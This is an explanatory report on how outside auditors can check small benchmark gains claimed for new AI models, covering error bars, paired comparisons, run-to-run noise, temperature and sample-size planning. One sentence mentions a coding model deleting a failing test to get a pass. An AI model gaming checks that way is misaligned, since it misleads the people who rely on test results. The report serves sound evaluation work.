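# Independent verification of small gains in AI evaluations

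## What an auditor is asked to confirm

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies publish test results when they release a new model. The results are mostly percentages, such as the share of programming problems the model solved or the share of harmful requests it refused. The companies usually claim that the new model scores a few points higher than its predecessor or fails slightly less often. In independent verification, someone outside the company checks whether that claim holds. Smaller gains are harder to verify because a lead of a point or two can come from better engineering or from luck in one run of the test, and the published percentage looks the same either way.

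### The parts of a test

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks and a rule for marking the answers. An evaluation is the process of giving a model a benchmark or some other test and reporting the result. Usage is not settled. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), uses "evaluation" for the set of tasks itself.

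The harness is the software that runs the model on the benchmark. It writes the prompt, supplies tools such as a code editor, allows or forbids retries, trims the record when it grows too long and enforces the time limit. A grader then marks each answer right or wrong. On a coding benchmark, the grader is usually a program that runs tests on the model's code. On other benchmarks, it may be a human expert or a second language model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, warns that the choice of that second model can have a sizable effect on the score. A figure such as 64% therefore describes a model's performance with a particular harness, set of questions and grader.

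An auditor is anyone outside the developer who checks a claim about an AI system, whether they are called an evaluator, assessor, verifier or certifier. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) makes the usual argument for using an outsider, which is that a company reporting on itself has doubtful incentives to be accurate. It also acknowledges that nobody had yet established techniques for auditing AI systems. Demand for audits has since grown faster than the techniques. In September 2026, six American technology companies signed an accord at the White House that includes a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

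An audit includes more than the evaluation it is based on. *Audit Cards* (2025) makes this distinction and argues that non-technical details, such as conflicts of interest, affect an audit's value, so two audits based on the same benchmark can deserve different amounts of trust. Some audits end in a certificate, a written statement that a named system met a stated requirement in a stated test. The certificate is meant to let other people rely on the result without repeating the work.

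### A worked case, and the noise in it

Suppose a developer announces that its new model is "2 points better at coding". On a benchmark of 500 tasks, the new model solved 320 (64%), ten more than the old model's 310 (62%). This hypothetical case will serve as the running example.

How far could luck have moved these scores? The standard error is the typical distance between a measured value and the value that endless measurement would give. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for a score $p$ that is an average of right-or-wrong marks on $n$ separate questions:

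$$SE = \sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$$

The new model's standard error is $\sqrt{0.64 \times 0.36/500}$, or 2.1 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, here from about 60% to 68%. The 95% means that if the test were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 intervals built this way would contain the true value.

But the claim is about the difference between two scores, and both contribute error to it. If an auditor treats the scores as independent, the standard error of the gain is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or 3.1 points. The interval for the gain then runs from −4 to +8 points.

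Miller recommends a paired comparison instead. The auditor goes through the benchmark task by task and records +1 where only the new model succeeded, −1 where only the old one did, and 0 where both succeeded or both failed. If the new model solved 40 tasks that the old one missed, and missed 30 that the old one solved, the average is still 2 points. But the standard error is only 1.7, because tasks that are easy or hard for both models drop out of the sum. The interval shrinks to between −1.3 and +5.3 points, which still includes both zero and a gain of more than twice what the developer claimed.

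If the auditor confirms a gain only when the whole 95% confidence interval lies above zero, then with a standard error of 1.7 points, the measured gain must be more than about 3.3 points. Under this rule, the auditor can still confirm a gain that isn't real or fail to confirm one that is.

A false confirmation occurs when an auditor confirms a gain that does not exist or is smaller than claimed. If the two models are equally good, luck will produce a measured gain of 3.3 points or more in about one in 40 checks. If the true gain is half a point, the auditor will confirm a gain in about one in 20 checks, and the developer may then present that verdict as support for the full 2 points.

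A missed confirmation is the failure to confirm a real gain. If the true gain is exactly 2 points, the auditor will see 3.3 or more in only about 22 checks out of 100. The probability of confirming a real gain of a stated size is called the power of the check, and 22% is poor. A verdict of "not confirmed" is very weak evidence against the claim, because the auditor would reach it in 78 checks out of 100 if the developer were exactly right and in 97 or 98 if there were no gain at all.

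Larger benchmarks make it easier to distinguish a small gain from chance. In Miller's illustration with fictional models, one model leads another by 2.5 points on 5,000 mathematics questions, with an interval from +1.2 to +3.8, but trails it by 3.1 points on 164 programming problems, with an interval from −7.2 to +1.0. Chance could explain the programming gap, even though it is larger, because its interval includes zero.

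### Three meanings of "2 points better"

This arithmetic assumes that everyone agrees on what the developer claimed. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a brief for policymakers, suggests asking what someone is claiming about a system, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. In the worked case, the first question has three possible answers.

The developer may mean that the new model is better on these 500 tasks. The tasks are then fixed, and the only chance involved is run-to-run variation, the change in score when the same model answers the same questions again. If both models gave identical answers every time, the ten-task lead would have no statistical error, but their answers vary. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that outputs vary even when the temperature (the setting that controls randomness in a model's choice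 of words) is zero, for other reasons such as the way a provider's servers batch requests. The auditor needs repeated runs of both models on the same tasks to support this reading.

A more ambitious claim is that the new model is better on tasks of this kind. The 500 tasks are then a sample, and the auditor must add question-sampling variation, which comes from having drawn these questions and not others like them. The intervals in the worked case apply to this claim. They assume for convenience, as Miller does, that the questions are a random sample from a larger pool, which he describes as "hypothetical, infinite, unseen". If the builders of a benchmark collected whatever tasks were easy to grade, the interval applies only to tasks that are easy to grade.

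Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call these two quantities benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the set, and generalized accuracy is performance across the broader universe of similar questions (NIST, *New Report*). The team analysed results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. On a set of difficult science questions, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The common formula, which divides the spread of the marks by the square root of the number of questions, gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. A developer and an auditor could therefore work from the same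 marks, make no mistakes, and disagree about whether one model leads.

A customer who reads "2 points better at coding" probably also expects the model to be better in use. Rerunning the benchmark cannot establish that, because real programming work may involve longer jobs, vaguer instructions and no ready-made tests. Stanford HAI cautions that benchmark performance does not always equal reliable performance in the world. In a comment to NIST, Princeton University researchers draw on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 leading models, scored on twelve measures of reliability. They call their findings preliminary, and consistent with a growing number of field reports of a gap between benchmark scores and what AI agents achieve once deployed. Evidence of better performance in use has to come from results such as finished jobs, accepted code changes and hours saved, measured in actual use or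 in a trial that closely imitates it.

The headline suggests one reading, but a single benchmark run is evidence about the other two. If the auditor and developer do not settle at the start which reading is being checked, the auditor may confirm the narrow claim and lend support to the broad one.

### Four depths of checking

Auditors also differ in how deeply they check a result. The shallowest check is to recompute the score from the developer's logs, the stored record of prompts, answers and marks. This exposes arithmetic errors, copying errors and missing tasks. For example, Epoch AI reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini, because of problems with the test infrastructure. If the same thing had happened in the worked case, 320 solved tasks would be 67% of the 477 attempted but 64% of the full 500,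 a difference larger than the claimed gain. If the logs contain complete answers, the auditor can also regrade a sample of them.

Recomputing results from the logs cannot show what happened before the auditor received them. The developer may have run the test five times and handed over the best run, or tested a version of the model that it never released. *More Context, Same Budget* (2026), a paper on a method for retrieving stored information, is unusually clear about the limits of recomputation. A separate verifier recomputed its results from a sealed package, but the package did not contain the source documents needed to rerun the experiment. The paper describes the recomputation as meaningful evidence of numerical consistency but does not call the work fully reproducible.

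A rerun is a more thorough check, in which the auditor gives both models the same 500 tasks in the same harness and collects new answers. This can reveal that the published result came from a lucky run, was the best of several runs, or depended on a setting the developer did not disclose. However, the auditor's own set-up can also introduce errors. Epoch AI found that the biggest source of errors in its evaluations is faults at the companies that serve models over the internet. Some of these companies cut answers off early or return empty ones, and the problem is worse for newly released models. If a rerun comes out below the published score, the auditor has to rule out such faults before blaming the developer.

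A rerun repeats every flaw in the benchmark. If the answer key is wrong on 20 tasks, it will be wrong on the same 20 in the rerun. If the new model's training data contained the tasks and their solutions, the rerun will reproduce the inflated score. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) concludes from three experiments that benchmark scores reflect both memorisation and real generalisation, and compares this to a student having seen the exam paper in advance.

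For that problem the auditor needs questions that the developer has never seen. In July 2026 NIST started a programme that tests models on datasets the agency keeps out of developers' reach, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on third-party auditing, tried a more elaborate arrangement with Google. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI tested the model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unused prompts from an established safety benchmark. Both parties first approved the code, and hardware-based checks confirmed what was running. The encrypted prompts and the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) then entered a sealed computing environment at Google, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade its run. The pilot is good evidence that a test on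 hidden questions can work with a proprietary model, but outsiders cannot use it to judge the model, because AVERI's report to Google was confidential and nobody published a safety score.

New questions may be harder or easier than the old ones, so comparing a new score with a published one proves little. The auditor has to run both models on the new questions and compare the new gain with the original gain. That comparison is less precise than either gain alone. Suppose the gain in the worked case falls from 2 points on the original tasks to zero on 500 new ones. If each gain has a standard error of 1.7 points, the difference between them has a standard error of 2.4 points. A fall of 2 points could then easily be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that the developer trained on the test. If the new questions use the old format and grader, any faults in those also carry over.

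An auditor can find such faults by testing with a different method. Experienced programmers might review code from both models without knowing which model wrote it, or a firm might try the two models on its own backlog of repairs. Reviewers can notice code that passes the automatic tests but does the wrong thing, or a model that deleted a failing test to get a pass. The International Network recommends checking automated grading against human judgement on a representative sample for a similar reason. NIST also accepts, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective of an evaluation.

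Another method measures something else, such as reviewers' preferences or hours saved. These do not convert into points on the benchmark, so they can neither confirm nor refute the 2-point gain. If the two methods give conflicting results, the auditor still has to find out which is misleading. Human reviewers are also expensive, so such studies tend to be small and have large standard errors.

A deeper check doesn't make the shallower ones unnecessary. A new model can do well on fresh questions even if the published 64% contains an addition error. In practice, the choice of checks often depends on access and time. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before release and reduced the scope of its assessment to fit, but got only four. SecureBio disclosed this under a voluntary standard,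 according to which an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

### What a claim has to specify

However deep the audit, an auditor can only check a claim that is specific enough to be wrong. Six items supply most of the detail needed. The table gives them for the worked case, which is invented throughout.

| Item | In the worked case | What stays open if the developer omits it |
|---|---|---|
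| Model version | The exact release, its settings for temperature and reasoning effort, and the service that ran it | Whether the auditor is testing the same system |
| Question set | Version 1.0 of the benchmark, all 500 tasks, with crashes counted as failures | Whether the two percentages share a denominator |
| Harness | Name and version, tools, attempts per task, time and length limits | Whether the model or the software around it produced the gain |
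| Number of runs | One run of each model, none discarded | Whether 64% is a typical run or the best of several |
| Comparison model | The old model, tested again under identical conditions | Whether 62% comes from an older test with a weaker harness |
| Margin | A true gain of at least 1 point | Which result would count against the claim |

Much of this is already standard advice. The International Network asks testers to keep full logs and to record the model version, the provider, the exact state of the code and all settings. EvalEval, a project that collects evaluation results in a common format, asks for details including the harness version, the reasoning budget, the maximum output length and the number of attempts. These details matter for a gain of 2 points because they can also change the score. Epoch AI reports that changing only the harness moved one model's score on SWE-bench Verified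 by up to 11% and another's by up to 15%.

The margin is easy to overlook because a claim sounds complete without it. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examines claims that a compressed model, one made smaller to reduce running costs, performs as well as the original. Some of these claims set no limit on how much worse the compressed model may be, so no measurement could contradict them. The paper also finds that developers do not always put the claim into words. It compares six model cards (the data sheets that accompany a model) from one publisher, all with the same kind of evidence. The claim appears as a sentence in three cards, as two scores side by side in two, and only as a table cell in one. Six cards from one publisher are a small sample, and one researcher classified them without a second reader. Still, the difficulty is general. An auditor who finds 64 and 62 in adjoining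 cells has to write the claim before checking it, and the developer can later reject the wording.

The claim "2 points better" also lacks a margin for how far the true gain can be from 2 points. If the true gain is 0.8 points, one reader will say that the developer was roughly right, and another that the developer claimed more than double the true gain. If a margin of 1 point had been fixed beforehand, they could disagree only about the measurement.

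### How many published claims an outsider could check

Two audits presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026 estimate how often developers supply enough information for outsiders to check their claims. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury took 61 claims about performance, reliability and safety from 16 public documents by 12 model creators. He used a purpose-built rubric with six reproducibility fields to assess whether an outsider could validate each claim using only the information released with it. Only 21% were directly verifiable. The main causes of failure were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test protocol and lack of access to the context in which the developer ran the evaluation.

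Chaudhury presents the audit as a proof of concept, so the 21% figure, which represents 13 of 61 claims, should be treated with caution. Even if the 61 were a random sample, the 95% interval would run from about 11% to 32%. Claims from the same document probably resemble one another, which makes the real uncertainty larger. The rubric is also new, and a stricter or looser one would change the figure. Most importantly, the audit measures whether people could check the claims, not whether they are true. A developer may have run an excellent test but described it too vaguely for anyone to check.

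A larger study, Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, found a higher percentage using a different standard. It rated 412 claims from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and from 24 reports of the HELM benchmarking project. On a three-point scale, 38.1% of the claims were well supported and 20.1% were unsubstantiated. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. In both studies, only a minority of claims met the study's standard. The two percentages do not conflict, because "well supported" is arguably an easier standard than "directly verifiable" and the studies covered different documents.

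Chaudhury proposes a disclosure standard aimed at the failures he found. A developer can provide clear wording and a full protocol in a page or two of text. Access to the questions is harder to provide, because publishing them so that anyone can rerun the test may also put them in the next model's training data.

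## How much scores vary by chance

Even if a developer discloses the model version, the harness, the number of runs and everything else an auditor needs for a rerun, the scores can differ the second time. They would also have differed if the benchmark's builders had chosen other tasks. An auditor who measures only one of these two effects can be badly overconfident about a gain of 2 points.

### Splitting the variance of a score

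The variance of a score is the square of its standard error. Variance is convenient here because you can add variances from independent sources, but not standard errors.

Suppose a model has some probability $u$ of solving each task, close to 1 for the tasks it nearly always solves and close to 0 for those it nearly always fails. If an auditor gives it $n$ tasks, runs the whole test $K$ times and averages the results, the variance of the score is

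$$SE^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(V_q + \frac{V_r}{K}\right)$$

$V_q$ is the variance of $u$ across tasks, which produces question-sampling variation. $V_r$ is the average of $u(1-u)$ across tasks, which produces run-to-run variation. Miller derives this split from the law of total variance. With a single run, $V_q$ and $V_r$ add up to $p(1-p)$, so the standard error reduces to the simple formula.

A single run cannot show how much of a score's uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks and how much from randomness in the model's answers. For example, one model might always solve the same 320 of 500 tasks and always fail the other 180, while another has a 64% chance of solving each task. Both would score about 64%, with a standard error of 2.1 points. If the auditor reran the same tasks, the first model would score exactly 64% every time, while the second would typically land about 2 points above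 or below its average. But a new set of 500 tasks would move the first model's score just as much.

Rerunning a fixed test therefore reveals only $V_r$, because the tasks never change. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of 100 true-or-false questions on which one model gets 50 right and another 52. If both models always repeat their answers, every rerun will reproduce the two-question lead. But on another draw of 100 questions, a model that knows half the answers would typically score about 5 above or below 50, so a lead of 2 could easily be chance.

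Tests with the same score can differ in how much of the chance variation comes from reruns and how much from the choice of questions. In Keller and colleagues' analysis of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. The models answered each table problem more consistently, but their success varied more from one problem to the next. Reruns would therefore make the table score look more reliable, but with equal numbers of questions, the single-run standard errors would be about the same.

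To estimate $V_r$, an auditor needs at least two runs and should keep the mark for every question. Estimating it from the spread of a few overall scores wastes most of the information. In a simulation by Wang with 100 questions and five runs, that estimate had a variance about 500 times larger than one computed question by question. The question-by-question method assumes that chance affects each question independently, so it would miss the effect of a server fault that spoiled a whole run.

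### The noise in a gain

The variance of the difference between two models' scores splits in the same way. Pairing the scores by question reduces only the part that comes from question sampling, because each model's random variation on a given question is independent of the other's.

Wang measured both parts for more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks, and found that the total was surprisingly predictable. For models with similar scores, the paired variance per question is about $p(1-p)$, so

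$$SE(A-B) \approx \sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$$

The paired difference between two models' scores is about as noisy as one model's score. Without pairing, its variance would be twice as large.

Wang explains the $p(1-p)$ rule by assuming that two models of similar strength have the same probability $u$ of solving a given question. Their marks then differ only through luck, and the variance of the difference on that question is $2u(1-u)$. Wang also assumes that the values of $u$ follow a U-shaped curve, the Beta$(p, 1-p)$ distribution, so that models nearly always solve or nearly always fail most questions. The average of $2u(1-u)$ is then exactly $p(1-p)$. The curve fits the measured data well. But the rule also held in some tests where question-sampling variation was too large for this explanation, and Wang leaves open whether it will keep holding there.

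In the worked case, the scores are 62% and 64% on 500 tasks, so $p$ is about 0.63. With one run of each model, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.63 \times 0.37/500}$, or 2.2 points. The claimed gain of 2 points is less than one standard error, and its 95% interval runs from about −2.2 to +6.2 points.

This interval is wider than the earlier paired one, which used a standard error of 1.7 points because it assumed that the two models disagreed on 70 tasks. Wang's rule implies about 117 disagreements for models at this level, so the earlier pair agreed unusually often. An auditor who has the marks for each task should count the disagreements. One who has only the two published percentages should assume a standard error of 2.2 points. With that error, a real gain of 2 points would have about a 15% chance of producing a measured gain large enough to confirm.

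Wang also found that run-to-run variation is usually the larger part of the noise in a paired comparison. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from question sampling was typically less than half that from run-to-run variation. For two models trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, the ratio was about a sixth. Auditors can reduce this larger part of the noise by averaging repeated runs, which doesn't reduce question-sampling variation.

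Wang's figures below show how much this can help on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. They are for two models that each solve about half the problems.

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run each | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, average of many runs | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run each | 4 points | 8 points |
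| Paired, average of many runs | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing requires no extra computing if the auditor has the marks for each question, but averaging does. Neither is enough alone to detect a difference of 5 points, and even together they may not be enough to confirm a gain of 2 points on a benchmark this small.

However, on multiple-choice tests where models do little better than guessing, the noise is larger than $p(1-p)$ implies. Wang's data come only from tests of correctness, so it is unclear whether the pattern holds for other measures, such as ratings of writing quality.

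### Ten runs of the same agent

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, directly measured how much scores vary between runs of coding agents, systems in which a model uses tools to work through a task in many steps. They combined three models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) with two harnesses and two temperature settings, which made 12 configurations. They ran each configuration ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 attempts in all.

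Within a configuration, the best and worst of ten runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. A typical pair of runs differs by much less, so the standard deviation, which measures the typical distance of a run from the average, is more useful to an auditor comparing two runs. It was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent would differ by 1.7 points on average. About one pair in three would differ by at least 2 points, and about one in six by at least 3 points.

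One configuration is very close to the worked case. Devstral-2, run at a temperature of 0.2 in a minimal harness that the researchers wrote, solved 63.5% of tasks on average. Its ten scores ranged from 61.8% to 65.0%. Both 62% and 64% lie inside that range, so the same agent could have produced both the old model's score and the new model's.

These measurements also support Wang's rule. If each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, close to the 2.2 that the rule gives for the worked case. The noise may be somewhat smaller in other tests, as Bjarnason and colleagues cite another team that found a median standard deviation of 1.2 points on the same benchmark.

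Most of the variation comes from tasks that an agent solves on some attempts and fails on others. Over five attempts, Devstral-2 in the minimal harness solved about 49% of tasks every time, failed about 24% every time, and had mixed results on the other 27%. DeepSWE-preview, in the harness used for its training, had mixed results on 37%.

These results may not carry over to stronger agents, because the best configuration here solved under two-thirds of the tasks. If two agents each solve about 90%, $p(1-p)$ falls to 0.09, and Wang's rule gives a standard error of 1.3 points for the difference on 500 tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to increase the variation, because small differences early in an attempt have more time to grow, but they did not test this.

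### Why temperature 0 does not remove the noise

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Lowering a setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens rarer. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so identical prompts should produce identical answers.

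Scores can vary between runs even at temperature 0. In that setting, the scores of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested still had standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.8 points. The main reason is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change the result. A machine that keeps three digits and adds 0.4 to 100 gets 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 101. A server that handles many users' requests in one batch may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, and different hardware can have a similar effect. These tiny errors can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely, and the model then continues from a different text. Tools can also add variation, for example if a command takes longer on one run than on another.

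Bjarnason and colleagues describe two attempts by Qwen3-32B at the same task from Django, a widely used web framework. At temperature 0, the model produced identical text in both attempts for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one attempt continued with a plan to "search" for a piece of code and the other with a plan to "check" the source. In the "search" attempt, the model searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place. In the "check" attempt, it searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

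Setting the temperature to 0 mostly delays the point at which two attempts diverge. For DeepSWE-preview in the minimal harness, the median point of divergence moved from the 5th token to the 56th at temperature 0, which is still very early in an attempt. Fixing the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, doesn't always remove the variation either. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) cites earlier work that found differences between runs even with a fixed seed and zero temperature.

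At temperature 0, the standard deviation was higher in four of the six comparisons and unchanged in the other two, which the researchers found counter-intuitive. But a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is itself uncertain by about a quarter, so the increases may be due to chance. The evidence that variation persists at temperature 0 is much stronger.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, even where this would work, and gives the example of a true-or-false test on which the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Here $V_q$ is 1/12 and $V_r$ is 1/6, which add up to 1/4. At temperature 0, the model always gives its likelier answer, so it always gets a question right if its probability was above one half and always gets it wrong otherwise. $V_r$ drops to zero, but $V_q$ rises to 1/4. The total is unchanged,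 so a single run is no more precise, and $V_q$, which averaging over runs cannot reduce, has tripled. On 500 questions, an auditor who averaged many runs could get the standard error down to 1.3 points at the original temperature, but it would stay at 2.2 points at temperature 0.

Wang saw this shift in real data from CRUXEval, a benchmark that tests understanding of short programs. Run-to-run variation was larger than question-sampling variation at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while the total hardly changed.

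A lower temperature can also change the score. In Miller's second example, the probabilities of a correct answer range from one third to 1, and the expected score rises from 67% to 75% at temperature 0. With real agents, the score can fall instead. In the minimal harness, DeepSWE-preview fell from 31.4% at its recommended temperature to 20.4% at temperature 0, while Devstral-2's score barely changed. An auditor who lowers the temperature may therefore be testing a system that performs quite differently from the one in the claim.

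Auditors can remove run-to-run variation by recording the model's probability for the correct answer instead of letting it answer. Miller recommends this for multiple-choice tests where the answer is a single token. The method doesn't work for agents or for models that reason at length before answering, so auditors of coding claims have to repeat the test and average the scores.

### Questions that come in groups

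All of these calculations treat the questions as independent. But some benchmarks include several questions about one passage, or the same problem in several languages. A model that misreads a passage will probably get several of its questions wrong, so ten questions about one passage provide less information about the model's ability than ten questions about ten passages.

Miller corrects for this with clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences:

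$$SE_{clustered}^2 = SE^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{\text{pairs}} d_i d_j$$

Here $d_i$ is the mark on question $i$ minus the average mark. The sum counts each pair of questions in the same group once. A pair adds to the variance if both marks are above average or both are below it. If questions in a group have nothing in common, the pairs cancel out and the ordinary standard error remains.

For Anthropic's models, the correction was large on some benchmarks and small on others. The standard error tripled from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Because precision grows only with the square root of the number of questions, the DROP score was about as precise as a score from 1,000 unrelated questions. The standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, but only from 0.46 to 0.51 on RACE-H,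 a reading test with about three questions per passage.

These figures are for single scores, and the correction for a gain may be smaller. In a paired comparison, a passage that confuses both models doesn't affect the difference between them, and random variation between runs does not usually cluster by passage. The correction matters most when the improvement is concentrated in a few groups of questions. Suppose the 500 tasks in the worked case come from a dozen software projects, and the new model's ten-task lead comes entirely from one of them. The new model may have learned that project's conventions without becoming better at coding in general. Miller gives a clustered formula for paired differences that accounts for this. Wang's measurements do not include the correction, so the rule of thumb may underestimate chance variation on benchmarks with grouped questions.

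### What the error bar should cover

Researchers disagree about whether published error bars should include question-sampling variation. Miller and Wang think they generally should, because people usually care more about the ability behind a score than about the particular questions. Wang considers it incorrect to base confidence intervals for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, only on run-to-run variation. Wang makes exceptions when the questions themselves are the goal, such as a driving theory test with a published question list or a famous unsolved problem.

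The opposing approach treats the benchmark as a fixed bank of questions and measures only how well a model does on that bank. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* uses this approach to estimate a model's score from a fraction of the questions. This avoids the often doubtful assumption that the bank is a random sample from a larger population, but the resulting interval applies only to the questions in the bank.

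Official guidance has not settled which kind of variation a confidence interval should cover. Keller and colleagues, writing for NIST, say that no single formula suits every evaluation. They consider it reasonable to include question-sampling variation when an evaluator wants to make a claim that extends beyond the questions tested, and they ask evaluators to say which kind of accuracy they are estimating. They also propose a third method, a statistical model that estimates both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model. It gives narrower intervals for accuracy on similar questions but relies on more assumptions about the data. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends several trials per question and a measure of uncertainty, such as a standard error or a confidence interval, but does not specify which kind of variation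 the interval should cover.

An auditor should use the wording of the claim to decide which sources of variation the error bars should cover. A developer who claims a model is better at tasks of this kind should not support the claim with error bars that cover only run-to-run variation.

With one run of each model, an error bar that leaves out question sampling is only slightly too short. Suppose that in the worked case the standard error from question sampling is half the one from run-to-run variation, which is roughly the upper end of what Wang found on MATH500. Run-to-run variation then contributes 1.9 points and question sampling 1.0, which combine in quadrature to give the total of 2.2.

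After 100 runs of each model, the choice of standard error matters a great deal, because the run-to-run part has shrunk to 0.2 points while the question-sampling part is still 1.0. A gain of half a point would be more than two standard errors if only run-to-run variation is counted, but only half of one if question sampling is included. A developer could therefore call the gain highly significant when a new set of questions might easily reverse it. A gain of 2 points would be about ten standard errors counting only run-to-run variation, but would only just pass the 95% test with question sampling included. More runs would add almost nothing to the evidence that a gain would hold on new questions. The auditor could strengthen that evidence only by adding questions.

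## How many questions and runs a check needs

An auditor can make a check more precise by adding questions or runs, and can calculate in advance how many of each are needed to verify a claimed gain. In the worked case, the auditor needs about eight runs of each model to check whether the new model is better on these 500 tasks. Checking whether it is better on tasks of this kind in general requires far more than 500 tasks.

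### Miller's formula

For two models that answer the same questions, Miller gives the necessary number of questions as

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2 \left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the smallest detectable gain, which is the smallest true gain the check would confirm with the chosen power. It is written as a fraction, so 2 points is 0.02. The significance level $\alpha$ is the chance of finding a significant difference, in either direction, between two equally good models. The chance of missing a true gain of size $\delta$ is $\beta$, so the power is $1-\beta$.

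The two $z$ values convert these probabilities into numbers of standard errors. At the usual settings of 5% for $\alpha$ and 80% for power, they are 1.96 and 0.84, which add up to 2.80. A measured gain must be at least 1.96 standard errors above zero to count as significant. The true gain must be another 0.84 standard errors above that threshold for the measured gain to reach it 80% of the time.

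The terms in brackets are the variance of the gain per question. The question-sampling part, $\omega^2$, is the variance of the true gap between the models across questions. The two models have run-to-run variances $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$, and the auditor averages their scores over $K_A$ and $K_B$ runs, respectively. Because $\delta$ is squared, checking for a gain half as large takes four times as many questions.

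In Miller's first example, the models have no run-to-run variation, $\omega^2$ is 1/9, and the auditor wants 80% power to detect a gain of 3 points. The formula gives about 969 questions, and Miller suggests that new benchmarks should contain at least 1,000.

This example contains a small error. Miller gets an $\omega^2$ of 1/9 from two sets of scores with variances of 1/12 and a correlation of 0.5, but those numbers give 1/12, which requires about 727 questions. A correlation of one third would give 1/9. The advice to use 1,000 questions is still conservative, but the example shows how much the required number depends on a correlation that the auditor can only estimate beforehand.

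If the number of questions is fixed, the auditor can turn the formula round to find the smallest detectable gain:

$$\delta = (z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})\sqrt{\left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B\right)/n}$$

Miller applies this to a test with 198 questions, with $\omega^2$ again 1/9 and a run-to-run variance of 1/6 for each model. He reports that the smallest detectable gain is 13.2 points with one answer per question from each model and 7.5 points with ten. Recalculating gives 13.3 and 7.6. Even with unlimited answers, the smallest detectable gain would be 6.6 points.

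### Planning the worked case

In the worked case, Wang's rule gives the gain a total variance of about 0.233 per task with one run of each model. We assume that run-to-run variation accounts for 80% of this variance and question sampling for the other 20%. By the formula, a check with one run each needs about 4,600 tasks to reach 80% power. The actual 500 tasks give only about 15% power to detect the gain that the developer claimed. The smallest gain they can detect with 80% power is 6 points, three times the claimed gain.

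If the auditor has no more tasks, the only option is to add runs. The table shows how much this helps for two readings of the claim.

| Runs of each model | Power for "better on tasks of this kind" | Smallest detectable gain | Power for "better on these 500 tasks" | Smallest detectable gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 6.0 points | 18% | 5.4 points |
| 5 | 34% | 3.6 points | 64% | 2.4 points |
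| 10 | 42% | 3.2 points | 91% | 1.7 points |
| 100 | 53% | 2.8 points | over 99% | 0.5 points |

Ten runs of each model are plenty for the narrower claim but inadequate for the broader one. For the narrower claim, $\omega^2$ drops out of the formula, and all the remaining variance shrinks as the auditor adds runs. For the broader claim, $\omega^2$ stays in the formula and doesn't shrink, so power would reach only about 54% even with unlimited runs.

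The auditor would need about 1,280 tasks, with ten runs of each model, for 80% power on the broader claim. Even with unlimited runs, the auditor would need about 915 tasks.

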